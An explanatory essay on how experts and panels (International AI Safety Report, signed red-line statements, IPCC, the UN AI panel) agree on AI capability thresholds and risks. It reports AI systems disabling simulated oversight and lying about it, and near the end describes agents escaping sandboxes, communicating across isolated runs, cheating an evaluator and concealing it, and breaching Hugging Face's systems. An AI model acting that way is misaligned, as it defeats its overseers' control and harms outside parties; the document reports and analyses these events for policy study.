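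A prepared crux also needs to be kept up to date. The METR question from 2023 is already ambiguous, because "avoid shutdown" could mean renting computers from several companies so that some copies survive, or breaking into a secure data center, which is much harder. The opponents could review their list every six months, drop the questions that no longer divide them and redo their conditional forecasts. AI may reduce the work involved. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have already tried using it in a dispute among psychologists, described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

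Preparation can't shorten the time participants need to complete a laboratory trial. If novices need eight weeks at the bench, both camps still have to wait eight weeks, and someone has to decide what safeguards apply in the meantime. The agreement also binds only the people who made it. Skeptics who took no part can reject the trial, and are more likely to if few of them trust the skeptic who did. Organizers should therefore let each camp nominate its own representatives. This may take a few weeks longer, but it can be done before there is a model to argue about.

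## Agreeing on a text: the International AI Safety Report and signed statements

An adversarial collaboration binds only the few people who took part. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a much broader effort, a common scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Its contributors disagree about a great deal, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but they could produce a common text because they only had to describe their disagreements, not settle them.

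### How the report is made

As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the report. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works, supply the staff who organize the work. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing this secretariat until the project has a long-term international home.

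A team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior advisers (mostly well-known researchers), representatives of industry and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by governments and international organizations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues write that they considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

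Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. A company can therefore comment on a passage about its own models, but neither it nor a government can veto the passage. The chair and secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus over at least two meetings, and the chair decides if they fail. Panel members who still object to the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

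The government wrote these rules for the interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition, and planned to review them before later editions. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for 2026, in which independent writers control the content and the chair is ultimately responsible for it.

Giving one person the final say saves a lot of time. If each of 32 panel members had an independent 5% chance of rejecting any given sentence, all 32 would accept it only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If everyone had a veto, the writers would then have to renegotiate about four sentences out of five. Under the actual rules, the chair can decide and offer the objector a footnote.

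It is hard to tell how often panel members have wanted to record a dissent. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page headed "Differing views", but neither full edition lists one in its contents. Perhaps the panel members were satisfied, or perhaps they preferred getting a sentence softened to dissenting in print.

The 2026 edition opens with a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. Such disclaimers are common. A Carnegie Endowment paper on international scientific assessments of AI (2024), for example, includes a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

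Because of the disclaimer, a sentence in the report is not evidence that a particular senior adviser, or China, believes it. The contributors have agreed on a procedure and, for the most part, on a description of where they disagree. Nominating a panel member doesn't commit a government to anything either, because the panel gives only technical feedback and the report recommends no policies.

### Which governments nominated experts

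| Edition | Experts who contributed | Countries that nominated a panel member | United States among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Yes |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Yes |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 | No |

The European Union and the United Nations nominated panel members for all three editions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, did so for the two full editions. The 2026 edition describes its nominees as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total exceeds 30 only if it includes these three organizations, since Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the number of countries as 29.

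The United States seems to have dropped out late. The list of panel members on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, dated July 4, 2025, still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. An October 2025 update to the report still counted 30 countries. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version.

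It is unclear whether US officials objected to the content. They don't seem to reject every joint text, since the United States endorsed the nonbinding Delhi Declaration at a summit in India the same month. Brookings (2026) suggests the US government may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI.

The lack of US endorsement probably did little harm to the quality of the evidence. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities still helped write the report, and the largest American developers reviewed it. But American companies make most of the models likely to be the first to cross a threshold. If another government cites the report in an argument about one of those models, US officials can answer that they never endorsed it.

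### Findings, ranges and splits

The writers and advisers include people from opposite ends of the debate. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is on the writing team, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning that humans could lose control of AI, are also senior advisers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. The contributors don't include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has bluntly dismissed fears of an existential threat.

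With such a mixed group, the writers can state some things as findings, but on others they can only give a range of possibilities or report that experts are split. Three passages in the 2026 edition show the difference:

| Subject | Stated as a finding | Given as a range | Reported as a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but those capabilities are improving | No probabilities | Whether such scenarios are plausible at all |
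| Biological risk | AI matches or beats experts on many relevant tests | No estimate of the overall risk | How much the practical difficulty of making a weapon still protects people |
| Capabilities by 2030 | Training with far more computing power is technically feasible | From a plateau to AI that equals human remote workers | Whether AI will greatly speed up AI research |

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement about it to whether AI will become capable enough to undermine human control, whether it will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy it where it has the opportunity. A skeptic and someone worried about loss of control could use these questions to find out where they disagree.

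The International AI Safety Report states findings narrowly, as in its evidence on the second question. It reports that in laboratory tests, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. It adds that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught when they try such things, and that nobody knows whether the behavior is an early sign of anything worse. Kapoor and Hinton could probably both accept all of these statements.

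But the passage doesn't show how far apart the experts are. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others consider it likely enough to deserve attention. That description would fit forecasts of 1% and 3% as well as it fits 0.12% and 20%, the median forecasts of the skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The International AI Safety Report also warns that agreeing on thresholds for loss of control wouldn't be enough. It would still be hard to tell when AI had crossed one, because several capabilities might combine in ways that researchers don't yet understand.

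On biological risk, the report cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It treats uplift as a separate and harder question. One recent study found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks used as proxies for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found small effects or none. The report notes that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and tested models that soon went out of date. Another uplift study, partly funded by an AI industry group, had not yet reported its results.

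This is a fair summary of messy evidence. The report notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added safeguards to their 2025 models, but doesn't assess whether those models had crossed the threshold. An official can learn from it what the companies decided, but gets no second opinion.

The International AI Safety Report is least definite in its passage on 2030. It presents four scenarios developed by the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible. In the first, AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In the last, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own. The report says there is little consensus on which scenario is most likely and gives no probabilities. A government can therefore check whether its plans would work in each scenario, but it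 can't use the scenarios to decide how much to spend on each.

The text does give numbers for one part of this disagreement, which is much more informative than saying only that experts disagree. Forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two, a threefold speedup. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

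The writers could do the same elsewhere by polling their own contributors. "Some experts think so and others don't" is true whether the contributors divide 95 to 5 or 50 to 50. Readers could see the actual split if all the contributors anonymously answered ten precise questions, including whether particular models had crossed particular thresholds. The poll would take a week or two, and nobody would have to change their mind. It would show how a deliberately mixed group had judged the same evidence, but it wouldn't measure opinion in the whole field, because the contributors weren't chosen at random.

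### How soon the text went out of date

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, and the report came out on February 3, 2026, ahead of the India summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The process took a year, and at the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in that time.

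The report came out only about two months after its newest evidence, but people use an annual report for a year. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the newest evidence in this one will be 14 months old, and task length will have grown about 11-fold if it keeps growing at the same rate.

The first full edition had already run into this problem. Its writers finished on December 5, 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for o3 that were much better than any earlier model's. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report* rather than reopen the text. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had recently thought out of reach. He also warned that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. The note appeared with the report at the end of January, less than two months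 after the writers had finished. He could respond that fast because a chair's note didn't need a new round of drafting by 96 people.

In 2025 the team tried a more formal solution, the Key Update, which covers fewer subjects than a full edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could no longer keep up. The first update came out in October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to November 25.

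The October update reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had risen from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. The full edition in February 2026 gave practically the same figure, so policymakers who read the update had it about two months after the measurement instead of six. The update also recorded the three companies' decisions about biological risk, which they had made between May and August. That is quick for a document that a panel from 30 countries had reviewed, but the update again reported the companies' verdicts without adding one of its own.

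The full edition's time horizon figure was out of date on the day it was published. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and that reliable automation of long tasks "remains infeasible". The longest measured time horizon had reached about five hours by mid-January. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and even the low end of METR's wide interval for its time horizon was more than twice the published figure.

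The figure for the stricter measure, 80% success, became outdated just as quickly. The International AI Safety Report put that time horizon at 25 minutes, and METR's May estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model was more than seven times as long. The report had also projected that AI would be able to complete tasks of several hours at this success rate by 2027 if the seven-month doubling time held.

Even points that most experts agreed on went out of date. The 2026 edition reports that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. That may have been true when the contributors approved the text, but six months later OpenAI published its ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The report also quoted a forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's easier, undergraduate-level problems. AI had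 scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They could make these reviews safer to use by adding an expiry condition to each important claim. For example, they could have added a note to disregard the sentence about two-hour tasks once a model passed four hours. Policymakers would then know when to stop relying on a finding, even if nobody had replaced it.

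No third edition or further Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on July 1, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Objections to the report

Some people will distrust the report because of its chair. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he has the final say over the wording. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. The report's passage on loss of control mentions this approach as a promising research direction.

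The contributor list discloses Yoshua Bengio's role at LawZero, and the same passage covers many other approaches, from monitoring models' reasoning to training them in more varied environments. The report also includes the view that catastrophic scenarios are implausible, and Narayanan and Kapoor are well placed to object publicly if the text misrepresents people like them. These are good reasons to trust what the report includes.

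They are less reassuring about what the report leaves out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone who thinks AI's present harms matter more could accept every sentence and still feel that the choice of subject favors the other side. Bengio and colleagues reply that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the rest. The narrower scope helps with capability thresholds because the same number of experts can spend more time on the relevant evidence.

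The choice of countries is harder to defend. Only countries invited to the Bletchley summit could nominate panel members, which left out more than 150 UN members. But a small group that already had a mandate could start work at once. The interim report came out six months after the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment credited the project with achieving a great deal in a short time. Governments that had no part in it may still prefer to wait for a body they helped create.

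### Signed statements

Experts who want to say something quickly can write and sign a short statement. The text can be ready within days because the organizers choose whom to invite, and people who disagree don't have to sign.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a few dozen scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and Western countries, for a few days of discussion. The participants usually negotiate a short statement at the meeting and publish it soon afterward. The first meeting was in England in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

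In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

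These are close to capability thresholds, and leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on them in a couple of days, which is impressive. They could do so partly because the statement leaves out most of what a resolution criterion needs. It doesn't specify a test, a passing score or a judge, and "substantially" is vague. Two signatories could therefore disagree about every contested model.

The line about self-improvement shows how this might happen. AI does a growing share of the research that improves Anthropic's models, but people at the company still approve and direct the work. One signatory could argue that AI has not crossed the line, because people approved the work. Another could reply that approval means little if nobody has time to check what the AI is doing. The statement gives them no way to settle this. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, 16 months after Beijing, the participants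 were still asking governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

The Singapore Consensus is longer and covers a less divisive subject, the research priorities for AI safety. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on April 26, 2025, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions and companies. The organizers had circulated a draft beforehand, and the final version came out less than two weeks after the meeting. It sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment.

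Research priorities are easier to agree on than red lines because competing companies can all benefit from better ways to measure dangerous capabilities, much as rival airlines benefit from research into why planes crash. Research priorities also commit the participants to less. Someone who thinks AI is nowhere near a biological threshold and someone who thinks it crossed the threshold last year can both support better uplift studies.

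The number of signatures on a statement is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Suppose a field has 10,000 experts and 200 of them sign a statement. At least 2% of the field supports it, but organizers could easily find 200 supporters whether the true share was 20% or 80%. A random survey of only 100 experts would distinguish the two, because its margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

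Many of the same people sign one statement after another. Bengio also signed the "AI Red Lines" campaign of September 2025, as TIME reported, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao all signed the Beijing statement, which called for red lines, and all four have leading roles in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report, which they work on alongside Narayanan and Kapoor, makes no recommendations and describes catastrophic risk as a matter of dispute. Their opinions presumably hadn't changed, but they needed different people to agree to the text.

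Supporters of signed statements can fairly reply that they never meant them as surveys. A statement can draw attention to a neglected problem, and one with both Chinese and American signatories makes it harder for either government to claim that only the other side's scientists are worried. A list of five red lines also gives other people initial thresholds to turn into tests.

Organizers who want a statement to be persuasive in a dispute about a particular model should seek the signatures readers would least expect. Signatures from ten prominent skeptics on a sentence such as "we can't rule out that this model gives novices substantial help" would be more persuasive than 200 from people who had already said the same about the previous model. The organizers could draft the statement in a day and learn within a week whether any skeptics would sign. They should also publish the number of skeptics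 they asked, because ten out of 12 would mean something different from ten out of 300.

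## Panels modeled on the IPCC

Governments can easily ignore a signed statement they had no part in writing. Climate scientists have largely avoided this problem by working through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve its main conclusions. People have proposed a similar body for AI since at least 2018, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created one. The UN panel works much faster than the IPCC, partly because governments don't approve its text. But it lacks some of the IPCC procedures that let outsiders check how scientists reached a conclusion.

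### How the IPCC reaches a conclusion

Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Volunteer scientists write its reports by assessing published research, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Each cycle of reports takes several years, and the last complete cycle ran from 2015 to 2023.

Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, but a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses from the nominees. It looks for a mix of expertise, regions and experience. For the three main reports of the last cycle, it chose 721 of the 2,858 nominees.

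The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change shows where the time goes:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 |
| The bureau selects the authors | Early 2018 |
| Experts review the first draft | April to June 2019 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | March to June 2020 |
| Last date for newly accepted papers | January 31, 2021 |
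| Governments comment on the final draft of the summary | May to June 2021 |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | July 26 to August 6, 2021 |
| The IPCC publishes the report | August 9, 2021 |

Any expert can register as a reviewer, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. Reviewers made more than 78,000 comments on this report, or about 333 for each of its 234 authors. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the answers.

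At the final session, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence and try to reach consensus on each one. The authors attend and can reject wording that the full report doesn't support. Delegates can't rewrite the full report, but they can omit material from the summary. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

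The line-by-line government approval session, which critics of the IPCC often complain about, took only two weeks out of almost four years. The review rounds and the drafting between them took most of the rest. An AI panel that dropped government approval but kept two full rounds of review would still take years. Even the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, which covered a much narrower subject, took about two and a half years from the decision to write it.

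The two slow steps build different kinds of trust. Approval makes it hard for a government to say later that it never accepted a finding. Written answers to reviewers let scientists and journalists see which objections the authors received and why they rejected them. This record is useful even when review fails. For example, the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a passage the authors kept even though reviewers had questioned it. After the IPCC admitted the error in 2010, an outside review led it to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

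An AI panel could answer reviewers' comments in writing, as the IPCC does, without taking years. If 40 outside experts had a week to submit up to ten comments each, and 20 authors divided the comments equally, each author would have at most 20 to answer.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC also has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, which takes almost no time to use. Under guidance from 2010, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, limited evidence with low agreement gives the least, and authors have to use their judgment for the combinations in between.

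Here is how an AI panel might rate three statements about biology. The ratings are illustrative:

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models match or beat experts on many written virology tests | Robust | High | Very high |
| The models of mid-2025 gave novices little extra help in finishing laboratory work | Limited, mainly one trial with 153 people | Medium | Low |
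| The models of late 2026 would give novices substantial help in a laboratory | Limited, with no trial yet | Low | Very low |

Very low confidence in the last statement would mean that the panel knows little about it, not that it is probably false. A minister could easily misread the rating as reassurance, so the panel should add that it also has very low confidence in the opposite statement.

When authors have enough evidence to give a probability, they can use a second set of terms:

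| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for the IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, so authors are supposed to choose the term with the narrowest range they can defend. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that ordinary readers take these terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers next to the words helps.

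For capability thresholds, the terms for low probabilities matter most, and they may be too broad. If a panel said it was "very unlikely" that a model had crossed a threshold, the probability could be 0.5% or 9%, and someone who wants safeguards whenever the probability is above 1% wouldn't know whether they were needed. A panel could instead report how many of its members put the probability above 1%, above 10% and above 50%.

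Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records. An AI panel has no comparable data for most thresholds, so its probabilities would be pooled expert judgments. The IPCC's vocabulary can make such judgments clearer but not more accurate.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modeled on the IPCC. It started work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum in which governments and experts ran joint projects. In October 2023, a group that included the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. The panel would have regularly assessed AI's capabilities and risks and, like the IPCC, recommended no policies. The Bletchley summit a few days later led to the *International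 AI Safety Report* instead.

The UN moved more slowly. An advisory body recommended a scientific panel in 2024, and governments agreed to create one that September in the Global Digital Compact. They then had to negotiate how the panel would work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a response to a first draft of the panel's terms, mainly addresses how to use industry's knowledge without giving companies control. It recommends a central committee of experts with two advisory councils, one representing civil society and the other representing industry, including small firms and companies that only use AI as well as the large developers. Working groups on particular subjects could also include up to three experts with ties to industry.

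This would help with a threshold dispute, because many of the people who know how to get the best performance from a new model work for its developer or for a competitor. But whether three is a safe number depends on how the group makes decisions. Three people in a working group of ten can't win a majority vote against the other seven, but if the group requires consensus, any one of them can block a finding that would cost their employer money.

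A panel also has to satisfy both governments and scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities, but that scientific credibility depends on being free to present evidence governments find uncomfortable. The IPCC handles this by having scientists write the full report and governments approve the summary. A faster panel can't easily do both, and the UN left the text of its AI panel's reports to the scientists.

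Copying the IPCC would be difficult because climate scientists mostly work from published papers and shared data, while the best evidence about a new AI model often belongs to the company that made it. The public part of that evidence tends to appear in company reports and blog posts, so a panel that waited for peer-reviewed papers would usually be describing old models.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and come from all five UN regional groups. They must produce a summary report every year and can publish shorter thematic briefs whenever they see a need. Like the IPCC, they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

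The resolution also restricts the panel to non-military subjects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes this to exclude the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The panel could therefore examine whether a model helps a lone novice make a weapon, but probably not whether the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping state weapons programs.

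The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, but two of the members are American. China and Germany also have two each, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries. American opposition probably affects the panel's access to evidence more than its expertise. The panel's job is to analyze existing research, so it can't make a company hand over test results, and the US government has the most influence over American developers.

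The panel first met on March 3 and published its preliminary report 120 days later, on July 1, which is extremely fast by the IPCC's standards. In that time, its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Setting up the panel took longer. Almost a year passed between the Global Digital Compact and the resolution, and more than six months between the resolution and the first meeting, but a standing panel has to be set up only once.

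The panel's annual report may be too slow to keep up with AI, though the United Nations called the panel a body "designed to move with the technology" when it announced the first report. The next report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. Any quick judgments will have to come from the panel's thematic briefs.

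### What the July report says about thresholds

The panel agreed that AI was improving quickly and that nobody could measure it well enough. It reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and the best score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. On a set of AI research tasks, AI agents beat human researchers when the tasks took up to two hours, but succeeded less often when they took eight. The panel warned that these research results came from older models and were a lower bound on what AI could do.

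The panel reported that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop a dangerous biological agent. It also listed this among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and called the extent of the risk "poorly understood". It didn't say whether any particular model had crossed a threshold.

The panel explained why such a verdict would be hard to reach. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft go through, the public largely has to rely on the developers' goodwill.

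The panel's report cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this last point and several others. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. An official who finds the same claim in both documents should therefore be careful about counting it as two independent assessments.

### "Broad, but not unilateral"

The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably they meant "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people publish together without settling every dispute, but readers learn very little from it about any single finding.

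Suppose each of the panel's 40 members rejects five of the report's 100 findings, which makes 200 objections in total. If the objections are spread evenly across the report, two members reject each finding and 38 accept it. If they are spread evenly across only ten findings, 20 members reject each of those ten, and the panel is evenly split on them. The phrase "broad agreement" describes both cases. Like the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*, the members could remove the ambiguity with an anonymous poll.

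The report contains other small mistakes that a slower review would probably have caught. It describes a rise in the Firefox browser's monthly security fixes from 20–30 to 423 as a 1,000% surge, although the increase is at least 1,300%. It compares today's jobs with those of 1945 in one place and 1940 in another. It also refers to a "general purpose AI partnership", apparently meaning the Global Partnership on AI. None of these mistakes affects the main findings. The panel describes the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so they were always going to do much of their scrutiny after publication.

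A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel hadn't shown that it was independent. They objected that it didn't explain how it decides what to write when members disagree, or how much support counts as consensus. They also thought it had smoothed over disagreements that the UN had asked it to document alongside consensus.

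The first objection seems right, but the second is only partly fair. On economics, the panel reports views ranging from estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold. It also reports a median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. But these views come from the literature, so a reader still can't tell how the panel's own members disagree. The July report gives no comparable range for catastrophic risk, where the members might differ most.

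Tucker and colleagues also want to know more about the panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund. It doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it provides no declarations of its members' interests. The critics stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC collects them confidentially and has a standing committee review them.

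The critics' own article shows why disclosure is useful. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the Omidyar Network has funded the outlet that published the article. Both facts appear at the end, so readers can decide whether they matter.

The panel's official statements answer some of the criticism. The July report says the panel had full discretion over its content. Members have formally promised not to take instructions from any government, and UN rules on experts' conduct apply to them. According to a UN transcript, Ressa told governments at a briefing that the panel was accountable to evidence "rather than to politics or profit". But readers can't tell from the members' promise whether a member owns shares in an AI company or receives research funding from one.

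The critics propose five reforms: a published method for reaching conclusions, records of deliberations, open reporting of disagreement with calibrated terms for confidence, stricter management of conflicts of interest, and more separation from donors and the UN secretariat. The method and the calibrated terms would add little delay once the panel had agreed on them. Publishing summaries of 60 meetings and answering all outside comments would take more work, and the panel might reasonably leave both until after it had issued an urgent brief.

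### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, the panel had a chance to show how quickly it could respond to an event. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data.

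The breach was part of a longer series of events in which no human directed the individual steps. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

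OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 26 and acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in late May the company had seen models escaping their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had let the evaluation continue.

| Date | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
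| Late May 2026 | OpenAI sees models escaping their sandbox | About 8 weeks before |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the breach | 0 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a fuller account | 36 |
| September 21 | The UN panel publishes its brief | 62 |

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out 62 days after the disclosure and 26 days after OpenAI's fuller account. That is a very good turnaround for an international panel of 40 people. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in 62 days.

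Several things made it possible. The panel already existed and could choose its own subjects. It didn't have to investigate the breach itself, because both companies had published accounts and METR had investigated independently. Governments didn't have to approve the text. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", to be replaced by later ones. The release also coincided with world leaders' annual gathering in New York, so the panel may have been working to that deadline.

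But the panel's task in this brief was easier than judging whether AI had crossed a contested threshold. Nobody disputed that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the panel only had to explain what this meant. If experts had disagreed about whether a model *could* break in, the panel would have needed test results that it has no power to demand. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra by early September, so the brief was about agents that were no longer the company's best.

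Latency was 62 days measured from the first public evidence, and almost four months measured from OpenAI's first warning signs. A faster panel could not have shortened the first half of those four months, the eight weeks before the disclosure, because it would have had no public evidence to assess. Every mechanism that relies on public evidence has the same problem.

### What the panel found and what it left open

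According to Bengio, researchers had warned for years that people could lose control of an AI system if its goals were misaligned, it was capable enough to pursue them, and its environment allowed it to. In his view, this incident met all three conditions outside the laboratory. The panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned AI systems find loopholes and conceal their actions, and that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

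The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two explanations of what had gone wrong. The default one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards aren't keeping up with capabilities. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals of their own, and that agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Better security might be enough if the first explanation is complete, but if the second is also true, it's unclear whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand them and plan around them.

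The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and said its uncertainty was not evidence that AI would stay controllable. It reviewed practices that governments might adapt from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for a while, because its restrictions didn't reliably constrain the agents. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and the incident falls well short of that. The definitions differ even though Bengio led both groups and the documents came out only seven months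 apart. A government that wants a tripwire for loss of control will have to choose a definition before the next incident.

The brief does record that experts disagree about the worst outcomes. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes it as saying that some experts consider human marginalization or extinction plausible, while others dismiss such scenarios as "highly unlikely". The panel adds that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood exists.

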